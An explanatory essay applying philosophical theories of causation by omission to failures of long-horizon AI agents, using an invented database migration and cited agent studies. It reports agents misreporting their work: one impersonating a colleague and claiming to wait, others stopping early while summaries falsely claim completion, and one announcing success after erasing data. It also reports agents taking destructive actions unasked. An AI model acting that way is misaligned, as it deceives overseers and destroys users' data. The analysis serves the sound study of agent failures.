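# Omissions and failures to act as causes in long-horizon agent behaviour

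## What is an omission in the run of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and reading the result of each before choosing the next. Agents now work through tasks of dozens or hundreds of actions, often with nobody watching each one. Some of the harm they do comes from actions, such as deletions, and some comes from failures to act, such as not checking a file or not asking what an instruction meant. Philosophers and lawyers call a failure to act an omission, and they disagree about whether an omission can cause anything. The question matters in practice for agents because people who investigate a failed run want to know which part of the agent's behaviour to change.

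### Runs, steps and late harm

Formally, a run is a list. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, write it as

τ = ((a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (a_T, o_T))

where aᵢ is the action at step i and oᵢ is the observation that the environment returns, for instance the output of a command or a colleague's reply. A step is one such pair. The whole list is the trajectory, or run, and the agent picks each new action on the basis of the task and all the pairs so far. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors in agents, also includes the reasoning text that the model writes along the way, where the system keeps it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add the state of the world after each step, of which the agent sees only a part. Their addition matters for omissions, since a database can lack half its rows for twenty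 steps before any observation shows it.

Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of state, respecting dependencies or recovering from trouble over repeated interactions. They don't set a number of steps, and one run they describe shows why. An agent in a simulated software company had to use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 agent actions changed anything outside the agent. Renaming the account was plainly something the agent did. It is harder to say where the long wait went wrong, because waiting is sensible if the question went to the right person, and the agent never checked that it had.

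Harm is delayed when it shows only many steps after the fault, or after the run is over. Delay seems to be common. In 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. These figures are rough because a language model annotated the runs and many of them were short question-answering tasks.

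### A migration that loses records

In an invented case, a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. At step 3 the agent reads the instruction "drop inactive accounts", which could mean accounts that customers have closed or accounts that nobody has logged into for a year. The writer meant closed accounts, but the agent chooses the other meaning without asking anyone. At step 12 it backs up the old database, and the backup tool's output reports success but also shows a file size of zero. At step 20 the agent deletes the wrong accounts from the new database. At step 38 it erases the old one and announces that the migration is complete. A week later customers complain that they cannot log in, and the company notices the loss.

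| Step | What happens | What could still prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The agent reads "drop inactive accounts" | Asking what "inactive" means, steps 4 to 37 |
| 12 | The backup reports success but is empty | Reporting the empty backup, steps 13 to 37 |
| 20 | The agent deletes the wrong accounts from the new database | Comparing row counts, steps 21 to 37 |
| 38 | The agent erases the old database | Nothing |
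| A week later | The company notices | Nothing |

An omission's window is the set of steps during which the missing action could still have prevented the harm. All three windows close at step 37 because the old database holds every record until then. A question at step 30, ten steps after the wrong deletion, would still have been early enough, since the agent could have copied the accounts across again. Reporting the empty backup would have led to a working one, from which the company could have restored the accounts. Comparing row counts would have shown that more accounts were missing than customers had ever closed.

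All of this assumes that someone reads and answers the agent's question, and that the agent acts on what it learns.

### Omission and commission

The deletion at step 20 and the erasure at step 38 are commissions, actions the agent took. An omission is an action the agent could have taken at some point but did not.

The "could" excludes some cases that look like omissions from the outside. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a simulation in which agents had to book the steps of a job in a ledger. It counts an omission whenever a turn called for a step that was due and no valid booking followed. In some of these cases the agent declined in prose without trying to book the step, in others it tried with the wrong code, and in others it gave the correct reference but the ledger rejected it. The ledger has the same gap in all three cases, but in the last the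 agent did not omit anything.

An omission in this sense need not break any rule. Feng and colleagues study a narrower class, which they call obligations. These are safety-critical actions that the situation required but the agent did not perform. One of their examples is a real run in which the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a "Remember me" login to Rdiffweb, an open-source web application for managing backups. The agent changed the login code, saw the targeted tests pass and stopped. It never wrote the check by which the server rejects expired sessions, so an old session cookie kept working after it should have expired. Feng and colleagues find nothing forbidden in what the agent did, but the result was still unsafe.

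One study measured how often coding agents leave obligations unfulfilled or take forbidden actions, using a benchmark with separate tests for function and security. Among GLM-5.3 runs that passed the functional tests, 56.92% left an obligation unfulfilled and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the shares were 45.60% and 33.52%. A language model assigned these labels, and the label for a code edit can depend on how the edit is described. The same edit can be described as an action ("wrote an insecure login") or an omission ("left out the expiry check").

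The same ambiguity arises outside software. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, ask whether holding one's breath is a positive event or merely the absence of breathing, and how to treat the case of an action hero who survives poison gas that way. The question is somewhat easier for agents, because they act through a limited set of tools and every call is a discrete event. Any call that appears in the run is a commission. What a single call leaves out of its own contents, as in the login code, is still a matter of judgement.

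Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use "omission" in a sense that can mislead here. They sort runs that fail without any error message into two classes. A failure is an omission if the agent stops while the goal is still within reach, and a harmful action if some step puts the goal out of reach. By that rule the migration is a harmful action, because step 38 makes the records unrecoverable, and the classification leaves out the unasked question. The rule works for giving each failed run one label, which is their purpose, but it is too narrow for asking what a missing question contributed.

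The other usage nearly reverses the meaning. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, uses "omission constraint" for a rule that forbids something, such as "never use bullet points", and "commission constraint" for a rule that requires something, such as putting an incident number in every response. Mistral Large 3 followed the bullet-point rule 73% of the time at turn 5 of a conversation and 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. The decay in the title therefore refers to agents increasingly doing what they were told not to do, rather than forgetting to do what was required.

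### Three ways of not acting

In some settings, doing nothing is one of the actions an agent can choose. In the Arcade Learning Environment, software in which learning programs play Atari games, the actions are numbered 0 to 17, and 0 is NOOP, short for "no operation" (Farama Foundation, *Environments*). The game continues whether or not the player moves, so the program has to supply an action number at every turn. When it chooses to do nothing, the record shows a 0, and a reader can count how often this happened.

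A language-model agent usually works without such a clock. It produces an action, the environment responds, and the run grows by one step. If the agent does not ask about "inactive" at step 4, that is because it does something else, such as listing the tables, and the entry for step 4 describes that action. The question is missing from all 34 steps of its window, and each of those steps has an ordinary entry for whatever the agent did instead.

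The formats engineers use to store runs also record only what happened. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a specification for logging what agents do, covers user messages, agent responses, tool executions and feedback from the environment. OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording software operations, stores each operation as a "span". In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a span represents a call to a model that generates a response or requests a tool call, so a call the agent never made has no span. This is not a defect, because at any step there are countless things the agent is not doing, and a log could list them only if someone had decided beforehand which ones were worth listing.

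The agent that waited for Alex Turner is a borderline case. Each of its 81 turns left a log entry stating that it was still waiting, which is close to a recorded no-op. But the log has no entry for the message that the agent never sent to the real Alex.

An agent can also stop early. The log then has a final entry, often a call to a tool named "finish" or a message that hands the task to a person, but no entry for the work left undone. Naagarajan and Streif describe an airline customer-service agent whose run lasts four steps. It reasons, looks up the customer's details, reasons again, and transfers the customer to a human without making the reservation change the task required. No tool returns an error, and the handoff reads as fluent and courteous.

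Agents often stop early in at least one demanding setting. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents pursue long cases on behalf of patients, 1,053 runs were incomplete. In 744 of them (71%), the agent called "finish" with required work still open, while only 219 reached the action limit. Just 3% of the runs that finished early contained no operation at all. The agents' final summaries were also unreliable, since 233 of the 717 that clearly claimed the case was complete came from runs that had not reached every required outcome.

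To find an omission, an investigator needs an idea of what was due, which has to come from outside the log. This was easy for the bookings in the ledger, because the program that generated each task also tracked which steps had become due. It is harder when people must work out the list. Feng and colleagues had two experienced software engineers review agent runs for unfulfilled obligations, starting from a language model's draft. The two agreed on the complete set in 82.2% of cases before they discussed their differences. On the 240 runs kept after the review, the best of 14 existing language models without special training found 48.97% of the missing actions. The models did worse on obligations that arose earlier in the run, which matter most when harm is delayed.

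### An omission as the value of a variable

None of this settles whether an omission causes anything. For that one needs a way of reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and the usual tool is the structural causal model. It describes a situation with variables, which stand for things that could have gone differently, and equations, which give the value of one variable once the others have theirs. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock illustrate it with a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. The neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the equation is

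Dead = Hot × (1 − Watered)

The weather was hot and nobody watered the flowers, so Dead = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse. For example, killing the flowers with weedkiller would not make the weather hot.

An intervention replaces the equation for a variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Recalculating then shows what would have happened otherwise. An intervention need not be a human action. Setting Watered to 1 makes Dead 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, and setting Hot to 0 instead also makes Dead 0. Under the but-for test, X is a cause of Y if Y would not have happened without X. Courts use this test in injury cases, and it goes back at least to David Hume in 1748. By this test, the heat and the neighbour's failure to water the flowers were both causes of their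 death. The model represents the omission as the value 0 of an ordinary variable. Some philosophers object to the test because it counts omissions as causes, whereas they hold that absences cause nothing.

The migration works the same way with more variables. Let D be 1 if the agent deletes the wrong accounts and E be 1 if it erases the old database. Let Q, F and V be 1 if the agent, somewhere in the relevant window, asks about "inactive", reports the empty backup, or compares the row counts. L is 1 if the company loses the records for good:

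L = D × E × (1 − Q)(1 − F)(1 − V)

In the actual run, D = E = 1 and Q = F = V = 0, so L = 1. Changing any one of the five values makes L = 0. All five are therefore causes under the but-for test, two as commissions and three as omissions, and the equation gives no basis for ranking them.

Because the equation is a product, each of the three omissions passes the but-for test as a cause of the loss. The test has a well-known weakness, which does not arise here. Suppose that lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match at the same moment, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The forest would have burned without the lightning, and also without the match, so by the but-for test neither is a cause. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl repaired this by asking whether the fire depends on the lightning under the contingency that nobody drops the match, with limits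 on which contingencies may count. The same weakness would appear in the migration if a better agent both asked about "inactive" and compared the row counts. Either step alone would have saved the records, so neither passes the but-for test as a cause of the rescue.

The equation also leaves out time, because Q is 1 whether the agent asks at step 4, before any damage, or at step 37, with one step to spare. And Q uses a single yes or no for the whole chain from question to answer to changed behaviour. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) gives an example where two values are too few. A man comes home to a stuck door that opens only if he pushes it hard. A variable with two values, hard push or not, is enough to explain whether the door opens. If any push, however light, also sets off a burglar alarm, the variable needs a third value for a light push. Q likewise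 needs a third value once we consider an agent that asks and gets no reply.

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that modellers choose which variables to include and should be able to defend their choice. Once the variables are chosen, which equations are correct is a matter of fact that anyone can in principle check by intervening. In their example of a traffic accident, an engineer blames the road design, a sociologist the pub nearby and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up, and each answer is reasonable given the variables chosen. This freedom to choose variables is hard to limit when a model includes omissions. The equation for the migration has no variable for a database administrator who never looked at the agent's log, although she, like the agent, could have saved the records at step 30. If a modeller adds her and everyone else who might have stepped in, the but-for test will count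 each of their failures to act as a cause.

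## Why does the usual test make almost every inaction a cause?

The neighbour's failure to water the flowers in the previous section passes the but-for test as a cause of their death. But the flowers would also have lived if the postman, the family across the road, or a stranger in another country had watered them, so their failures to water the flowers pass the test too.

The earlier equation hid this because it had one variable for watering. With a separate variable for each of n people, it becomes

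Dead = Hot × (1 − W₁)(1 − W₂) … (1 − Wₙ)

where W₁ is the neighbour. In the actual week every W is 0 and the flowers die. Changing any one of them to 1 saves the flowers, and W₁ has no special place in the product. The neighbour may have promised to water them, but the equation has no term for a promise. Nor is the equation mistaken, since a Peruvian with a watering can really would have saved the flowers.

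Peter Menzies called this the problem of profligate causation in 2004, and Baltimore (2011) retells his examples in *Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation*. In one, a smoker gets lung cancer. The smoker would not have cancer without smoking, but also would not have it without lungs or without having been born, and it seems absurd to call someone's birth a cause of their cancer. Counting omissions adds many more causes. Bernstein, in *Omissions as Possibilities*, calls this part of the problem profligate omissions and gives a case close to the ones in this report. A technician skips a safety check and a plane crashes. The plane would not have crashed if the technician had done the check, or if Barack Obama had done it, so the test counts both omissions as causes.

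Under the but-for test, the absence of an event can be a cause even if the event isn't something a person does. The philosopher Helen Beebee (2004) describes Flora, who normally waters her neighbour's orchids but stops, and they die. The orchids would also have survived if the neighbour had installed a sprinkler that went off by accident, if the roof had leaked over them in the rain, or if a cow had wandered in and flicked a glass of water onto them with its tail. The absence of each of these events is therefore a cause of the orchids' death.

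David Lewis gave the test its standard philosophical form. In his theory, an event e causally depends on an event c if e would not have happened without c, and c causes e if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e. Chains allow for harm that appears long after its cause, but they also make a great many events count as causes. Lewis (1986), in the postscripts to *Causation*, accepts that a strong job reference can be a cause of the deaths of people not yet born. The reference changes who gets the job, which changes who moves where and who marries whom, and so which people are born and later die.

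Lewis did not want to deny that omissions cause things, but they fitted badly into his theory, which was about events. In his example, Fred sleeps through the time when he should have been taking precautions. Lewis could say that there was an event of omitting the precautions, which would have occurred whatever Fred did instead of taking them. But that event could have been sleeping, loafing or chatting, and Lewis elsewhere rejects events that mix such different activities. He could also say that there was no such event, and ask directly what would have happened if Fred had taken the precautions. Or he could say that the nap was the omission, though the same nap could have occurred without being an omission. Lewis thought that any of the three could probably be made to work, but he left them all unfinished.

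Whichever of these Lewis chose, one has to imagine Fred taking the precautions. Imagining the nap away is not enough, because he might have chatted instead. Likewise, suppose the migration log shows the agent listing the tables at step 4. If it had not listed them, it would have done something else, and most of the things it might have done would still have ended with the records gone. The loss depends on the missing question, which one can see only by imagining that the agent asked it. Bernstein makes the same point about her technician, who was having a snack when he should have been checking the plane. Even if he had skipped the snack, the plane might not have landed safely.

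None of this says whose omissions count.

### Counting the omissions in a run

In a run, each step of an omission's window is a separate chance to act. The agent could have asked about "inactive accounts" at any step from 4 to 37, which is 34 chances. It could have reported the empty backup at 25 steps, from 13 to 37, and compared the row counts at 17 steps, from 21 to 37. That makes 34 + 25 + 17 = 76 single-step omissions. Giving each its own variable turns the earlier equation into

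L = D × E × ∏(1 − Qₜ) × ∏(1 − Fₜ) × ∏(1 − Vₜ)

where each product runs over the steps t of its own window. All 76 of the new variables are 0 in the actual run, and changing any one of them to 1 makes L equal to 0. So the run has 76 omissions that are but-for causes of the loss, beside the two harmful actions, the deletion and the erasure.

Not asking at step 12 and not asking at step 13 can reasonably be described as a single omission that lasted two steps, but the steps are not always interchangeable. Asking at step 12 would have prevented the wrong deletion, whereas asking at step 30 would have led to a repair. Bernstein notices the same thing about the safety check, which takes half an hour and which the technician could have done at any time between one and three o'clock. The facts don't determine how finely to divide the missing check, so the number 76 depends partly on how the modeller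 chose to count.

The number is also an underestimate because the model includes only three kinds of helpful action. The agent could have saved the records in other ways, such as copying the old database somewhere safe or requesting approval before erasing it.

Suppose the company runs a second agent to supervise the first, and the supervisor can halt the migration at any step from 4 to 37 but only watches. That adds 34 but-for causes, for a total of 110 omissions alongside the same two actions. A third agent with the same powers would add another 34.

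Even an agent that the company never deployed could go on the list. Baltimore makes a similar argument against Lewis, who believed that other possible worlds are as real as this one but causally isolated from it. Santa Claus is possible, so on Lewis's view he exists in some other world. If Santa had watered Baltimore's lawn, it would not have wilted. Lewis's theory of causation therefore makes Santa causally responsible for the brown lawn, even though he cannot affect this world. Few philosophers share Lewis's view of possible worlds, so this contradiction is mostly a problem for him. But the same reasoning applies to a third supervisor that the company considered buying and didn't, because its absence also passes the but-for test.

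### Dividing responsibility among the causes

A long list of causes would be easier to use if the causes could be ranked. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for this, the degree of responsibility. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause being measured. Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

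In the migration, the loss already depends on each of the 76 omissions and on both actions, so k is 0 and the degree is 1 for all 78. Including the supervisor adds 34 more items with a degree of 1.

The measure drops below 1 only when something else would have produced the same outcome anyway. For the better agent, which both asks its question and compares the row counts, each step would get a degree of 1/2 for the rescue. But when an agent skips several safeguards, any one of which would have prevented the failure, each omission gets a degree of 1. A company presumably wants each safeguard to be enough on its own, and this means that the measure cannot rank the skipped ones after a failure.

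The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley developed for sharing the gains of cooperation, divides a fixed total among those who contributed to it. To apply it to the migration, we start with a hypothetical run in which all 78 items take their harmless values, so the agent asks, reports and compares at every opportunity and neither deletes nor erases anything. We then switch the items to their actual values one at a time, in random order, and assign the loss to the item whose switch brings it about. The loss appears only at the last switch, because a single remaining question or report would still prevent it. Each item is equally likely to come last, so each gets 1/78 of the loss. With the supervisor's 34 omissions included, each gets 1/112.

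We can add up these shares by type of behaviour and compare them with the shares from the previous section's five-variable model, which had one variable for each kind of omission.

| Behaviour | One variable per kind (5 items) | One variable per step (78 items) | With the supervisor (112 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion and the erasure | 40% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Not asking about "inactive" | 20% | 43.6% | 30.4% |
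| Not reporting the empty backup | 20% | 32.1% | 22.3% |
| Not comparing row counts | 20% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Supervisor not stepping in | – | – | 30.4% |

The agent does the same things in all three columns, but the share of the two commands that destroyed the data falls from 40% in the first to 2.6% in the second, only because the counting changed. If the log had split every step in the windows into ten smaller ones, the two commands would get 2/762, or about 0.3%. An omission's share depends on the length of its window, so the unasked question gets twice as much as the skipped comparison because the agent could have asked at twice as many steps. That is partly reasonable, since the agent had more chances to ask. But I doubt anyone would accept that the agent's deletion matters less because a supervisor was watching.

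In 2022, Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic studied responsibility in decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, where a group of agents acts step by step and each agent sees only part of the situation. They translated this setting into a structural causal model in which each agent's action at each step is a variable. An omission has no variable of its own, because the alternative to what an agent did at step 4 is anything else it could have done then. This shortens the list of but-for causes for the migration to the agent's actions at steps 4 to 37, each taken instead of asking a question, and the erasure at step 38.

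That is 35 items instead of 78, but they cover nearly every step of the run, and an innocent act such as listing the tables becomes a cause of the loss. The supervisor's actions, one per step, bring the total to 69. Triantafyllou and his colleagues mainly address other problems. They propose a new definition of a cause that accounts for how one agent's actions depend on another's, and they argue that an agent's responsibility should reflect how many causes it takes part in and whether it can manipulate its own share. Neither proposal distinguishes a deletion from a wait. A bare count of causes would give 35 to the agent that erased the database and 34 to the supervisor that watched.

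### Omissions that explain but do not cause

Some philosophers avoid counting almost every inaction as a cause by denying that omissions cause anything. Beebee does so on the grounds that causation is a relation between events, as when striking a match causes it to light. On this view, a failure to strike a match is not an event, so it cannot be a cause.

Beebee's denial that omissions are causes conflicts with the common-sense judgement that Flora's failure to water the orchids caused their death. She replies that the opposing view conflicts with common sense just as badly, because the but-for test also counts a stranger's failure to water them as a cause, and people think it wasn't one. She adds that ordinary judgements about omissions often follow moral expectations, and that causal facts can hardly depend on those. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, accepts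 that dependence and argues that causation by omission is partly normative.

Before giving up on omissions as causes, Beebee tries to shorten the list without using norms. She considers counting an absence as a cause only if the missing event happens in some possible situation reasonably close to the actual one. Flora used to water the orchids and could easily have done so again, whereas a stranger in another country could not. An engineer could try to measure this for a language-model agent by restarting it from step 4 a hundred times and counting how often it asks.

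Beebee raises two objections to her own proposal, and both also apply to agents. In the first, a dog goes blind because its owner ignores an eye disease. If the owner is so negligent that he would never have gone to the vet, the proposal no longer counts his neglect as a cause, any more than a stranger's. Likewise, if an agent asked in 30 of the 100 restarts, its failure to ask would be a cause of the loss, but the same failure by an agent that never asked anybody anything would not. The second objection is that nobody can say how close is close enough. Any cut-off, whether 30 in 100 or 1 in 100, would be arbitrary, and Beebee thinks an arbitrary decision should not settle what causes what.

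Beebee concludes that no omissions are causes, and explains why they seem to be. Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and Beebee points out that this can be done without naming a cause. "Kennedy died because somebody shot him" is true and informative even though it does not pick out a particular shooting. "The orchids died because Flora did not water them" is true in a similar way. The listener learns that the history of the orchids' death contains no watering by Flora, and that in the nearest situations where she did water them, they took up the water and lived. "The orchids died because you did not water them" is just as true. Beebee thinks people wrongly judge it false because it is a bad answer when someone wants to know whom to blame.

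In the migration, then, the deletion and the erasure are causes, while the agent's failure to ask is part of the explanation. An investigator loses very little by talking this way, because "the company lost its records because the agent did not ask" is still true and useful. The list is no shorter, though, since there are now 76 true explanations, and which of them are worth giving depends on the context of the enquiry. Beebee admits that her opponents can say the same about causes, and claims only that her view is no worse than theirs.

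The legal philosopher Michael Moore also denies that omissions are causes, but his main interest is in blame. If a lifeguard watches a swimmer drown, Moore can still hold the lifeguard responsible, because the death depended on his inaction. Moore treats this dependence as a separate ground of responsibility, usually weaker than causing the death. The distinction has some appeal for failed runs because it separates the commands that destroyed the data from the checks that would have saved it, without counting steps. But the drowning also depended on the inaction of everyone else on the beach who could swim. The law deals with them by asking who had a duty to act, which is a question about norms.

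Philosophers still dispute whether there is enough reason to deny that omissions cause anything. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* (2024) rejects a range of arguments for views such as Beebee's, including appeals to a simpler inventory of the world and to the principle that physical events have only physical causes.

### A lower grade of cause

In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe argues that a physical process links a cause to its effect. This process is the path of an object that carries a conserved quantity, such as momentum. A thrown rock carries momentum to a window, and the window breaks when the two exchange it. Someone who does not throw a rock has no such connection to the intact window. Dowe puts omissions like this in a separate category, which he calls quasi-causation.

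Dowe defines quasi-causation in terms of real causation. Suppose that B happened and A did not. The absence of A quasi-caused B if some process caused B, and A would have prevented B by interfering with that process. In the migration, the process begins with the agent's misreading at step 3 and ends with the erasure. Asking a question would have interfered with that process, so the agent's failure to ask quasi-caused the erasure. Dowe takes real causation as given, so his definition can be combined with almost any theory of causation.

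Dowe also does not try to keep the list short. His cases include a man who knew of a planned terrorist attack in London and did not report it, a man who was not in the pub where he would have overheard the plot, and a man who did not fly to Antarctica to save some penguins from a shark. He counts all three omissions as quasi-causes. He thinks people react to them differently because of knowledge, negligence and distance, and that these reactions are not evidence about causation.

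Ned Hall reached a similar division by a different argument, that the word "cause" covers two relations, production and dependence. Suppose a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy plane that would otherwise have destroyed a bomber, and the bomber goes on to destroy its target. The destruction of the target depends on the fighter pilot, but he has no part in the process that produces it. According to Hall, omissions never produce anything, though things can depend on them. Some philosophers accept Hall's distinction and say that only production should be called causation.

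Clarke, in *Absence Causation for Causal Dispositionalists*, is more willing to count absences as causes. He starts from the theory that causation happens when things exercise their powers, as food does when it keeps someone alive. A lack of food exercises no power, but Clarke says it causes famine deaths in a derivative sense, because food would have exercised its power to keep those people alive. He insists that derivative causation is genuine causation because derivative causes, like other causes, explain their effects and help to predict them, and changing them is a way to change what happens. By this standard, an agent's failure to ask a question is as much a cause as any other, since an engineer can change what happens by training the agent to ask.

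Clarke's view leaves him with what he calls the problem of proliferation. If Britain's failure to pay the famine relief it had pledged is a cause of some deaths, then so is the Queen's failure to give a large sum of her own money, although nobody expected it of her. A distinction between grades of cause separates the deletion and the erasure from the 76 omissions, but it puts all 76, and the supervisor's 34, in the same grade.

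### Can omissions be left out of causation at all?

Jonathan Schaffer objects to any such line because undisputed causes also work through absences. Beheading clearly causes death, but the blade does not act on the brain cells that die. It cuts the arteries, so blood stops reaching the cells and they die from lack of oxygen. If an absence of oxygen cannot cause anything, it seems that the executioner did not cause the death either.

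Dowe accepts the consequence. In one of his examples, a person kills a woman by holding her head under water for five minutes. Dowe counts this as quasi-causation because drowning works by keeping oxygen away, and he suspects that smoking may cause heart disease in the same way. He argues that people cannot tell from the outside whether a mechanism contains an absence, and that it makes no practical difference. He says that when we feel sure the drowning was causation, we are really sure that it was either causation or quasi-causation.

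Beebee's answer comes from a different example, in which somebody throws Flora into empty space. Beebee says the lack of air pressure does not cause Flora's death, but many events inside Flora's body do. One could likewise say that events in a severed head cause the death, but this would not obviously make the blade a cause.

The migration has the same structure as the beheading. When a customer tries to log in a week later, the server finds no matching record and turns her away, so the deletion locks her out by way of a missing record. Someone who says that the unasked question did not cause the lockout, because absences do nothing, would have to say the same about the deletion. The deletion would still have caused changes on a disk, but not the lockout, which is what the company cares about. So I think Schaffer's argument is decisive against separating an agent's omissions from its harmful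 actions by denying that absences are causes. Someone willing to say that drowning is not causation can keep that denial, but it no longer marks the boundary between what an agent did and what it failed to do.

### Counting every omission as a cause

Lewis and Schaffer instead accept the whole list of causes. In *Causation As Influence* (2000), Lewis revised his theory to define causation by whether, when and how one event depends on another. The revision addressed cases in which two causes compete to bring about the same effect, but Lewis saw that it did not reduce the number of causes. He argued that many true statements are inappropriate to make, for instance because they are irrelevant, misleading or already known to everyone. On this view, "The Queen's not watering the flowers was a cause of their death" is true, but there is almost never a good reason to say it.

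Clarke leans towards this answer because he thinks ordinary people often make the mistake it attributes to them. Every side has to say that people are wrong about something. Beebee says that they confuse explaining with causing, Dowe that they confuse quasi-causation with causation, and Lewis that they confuse an odd remark with a false one. Beebee doubts that people are making Lewis's mistake here. She says that most people would not happily agree that the missing cow was a cause of the orchids' death even if asked directly, a claim psychologists can test.

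Schaffer builds context into causation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes his account as a four-place relation, in which c rather than c* causes e rather than e*. A report on the migration would then read: "The agent's listing the tables rather than asking what 'inactive' meant caused the records to disappear rather than survive." This is better than most sentences in incident reports because it names the alternative. But the supervisor's watching rather than halting the migration also caused the records to disappear rather than survive, and only the context decides which of the two sentences is appropriate. Botterill and Lavelle, in *The Absent Relata Problem*, also use contrasts, combined with a study of the processes that actually produce an effect, but they find the accounts of Beebee, Dowe and Schaffer all unsatisfactory.

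Lewis drew another distinction among causes that uses no norms, though he offered it to explain why writing a job reference may cause deaths without being a killing. He suggested that killing requires insensitive causation, in which the effect would still have followed if the circumstances had been somewhat different. A point-blank shot kills under nearly any circumstances, while the effects of the job reference depend on many chance events.

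In the migration, the erasure at step 38 is insensitive in this way, because once it happens the records are gone. Not asking at step 4 is highly sensitive, because the agent had 33 later chances to ask and could also have reported the backup or compared the counts. Not asking at step 37 is much less sensitive. Ranking the 76 omissions by insensitivity therefore puts the late ones first. That is probably the wrong order for someone trying to improve the agent, since asking at step 4 would have prevented the wrong deletion as well as the loss.

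Leaving the choice of omission to context works well when someone is investigating for a particular purpose. An engineer who wants to change the agent's behaviour will focus on the question the agent did not ask, and a manager reviewing the supervisor will focus on why the supervisor did not step in. Both get true answers from the same list of omissions. But companies increasingly use programs to read failed runs in bulk, and a program labelling ten thousand logs has no such context to guide it. Somebody has to decide beforehand which omissions it should look for, and neither Lewis nor Schaffer offers a rule for doing that.

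### Responsibility without causation

So far we have assumed that someone is responsible for a harm only if something they did or failed to do caused it. Sartorio (2004) argues in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* that this is false, even if omissions can be causes.

Two workers at a chemical plant sit in separate rooms, each with a button, and cannot communicate. A leak is about to cause an explosion unless they press both buttons at the same moment. Each knows what to do but decides to go on reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. In a second version of the story, a machine controls the other button, and it jams.

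Sartorio argues in three steps. First, both workers in the original story are responsible for the explosion. Otherwise each could use the other's failure as an excuse, and neither would be responsible for a disaster that their wrongs together led to. Second, in the version with the jammed machine, the remaining worker's failure to press did not cause the explosion, because pressing would not have prevented it. Third, what one worker's inaction causes cannot depend on whether a person or a machine failed to press the other button. So the worker's failure did not cause the explosion in the original story either, even though he is responsible for it.

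The same thing can happen to the agent. Suppose the administrator had muted the channel where the agent would have asked its question. Then neither the question nor the administrator's attention would have prevented the loss on its own, so neither the agent's failure to ask nor her inattention is a but-for cause. The repair that Halpern and Pearl devised for the forest fire would count both as causes, because the question would have prevented the loss if she had been reading her messages, and her attention would have prevented it if the agent had asked. Chockler and Halpern's measure would then give each a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

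Sartorio thinks this repair makes the problem with omissions much worse. If we can imagine an obstacle away, then a man who stays on the beach causes a child to drown even when sharks would have killed him before he reached the child, because he would have saved the child if there had been no sharks. There is also no reason to stop at one obstacle. Sartorio once went to work in Madison without an umbrella, and a friend's plant died in Argentina. Had Larry been disposed to fly to Argentina and water the plant if she carried an umbrella, carrying one would have saved the plant, so her not carrying it caused the plant to die. The ordinary but-for test at least counts only failures to water the plant, whereas the repaired test makes any omission a cause of anything that happens afterwards. Halpern and Pearl do limit which contingencies count, and their model could produce this result only if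 it included a variable for Larry, so the argument is most serious for modellers who add variables freely.

She proposes that a person is responsible for an outcome only if they are responsible for something that caused it, which need not be their own act or omission. The workers' joint failure to press both buttons at once caused the explosion. Neither worker's failure was a cause by itself, but each worker is responsible for the joint failure. On this view, the loss of the records would be due to a question and answer that never took place, and an investigator would look at the arrangement between the agent and the administrator before either of them alone.

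It is harder to say whether the agent and the administrator would share the responsibility, as the two workers do. Sartorio excuses the worker whose partner is a jammed machine, because then the failure was not purely human. She does not discuss a partner that is a program choosing what to do next. If an agent that fails to ask is like the worker with the magazine, the administrator with the muted channel shares responsibility for the loss. If the agent is like the jammed button, the administrator is to blame only for ignoring her messages, and nobody in the story is responsible for the loss, except perhaps whoever chose the agent.

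## Can norms and defaults pick out the omissions that matter?

Unlike a stranger in Peru, the neighbour who promised to water the flowers and the administrator who muted her messages each failed to do something they were supposed to do. The philosopher Sarah McGrath proposed making such a failure part of what causation by omission is, so that fewer omissions count as causes.

### Normal preventers

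McGrath calls a missing event a would-be preventer of a harm if it would have prevented the harm had it happened. When flowers die for lack of water, watering by the neighbour, by the postman and by the Queen are all would-be preventers of their death. On her proposal, the absence of a would-be preventer is a cause if and only if, in the nearest situations where something prevents the harm, it is normal, by some standard that actually applies, for that event to be what prevents it. The neighbour's failure to water the flowers is therefore a cause of their death if he promised to water them, but the Queen's failure is not.

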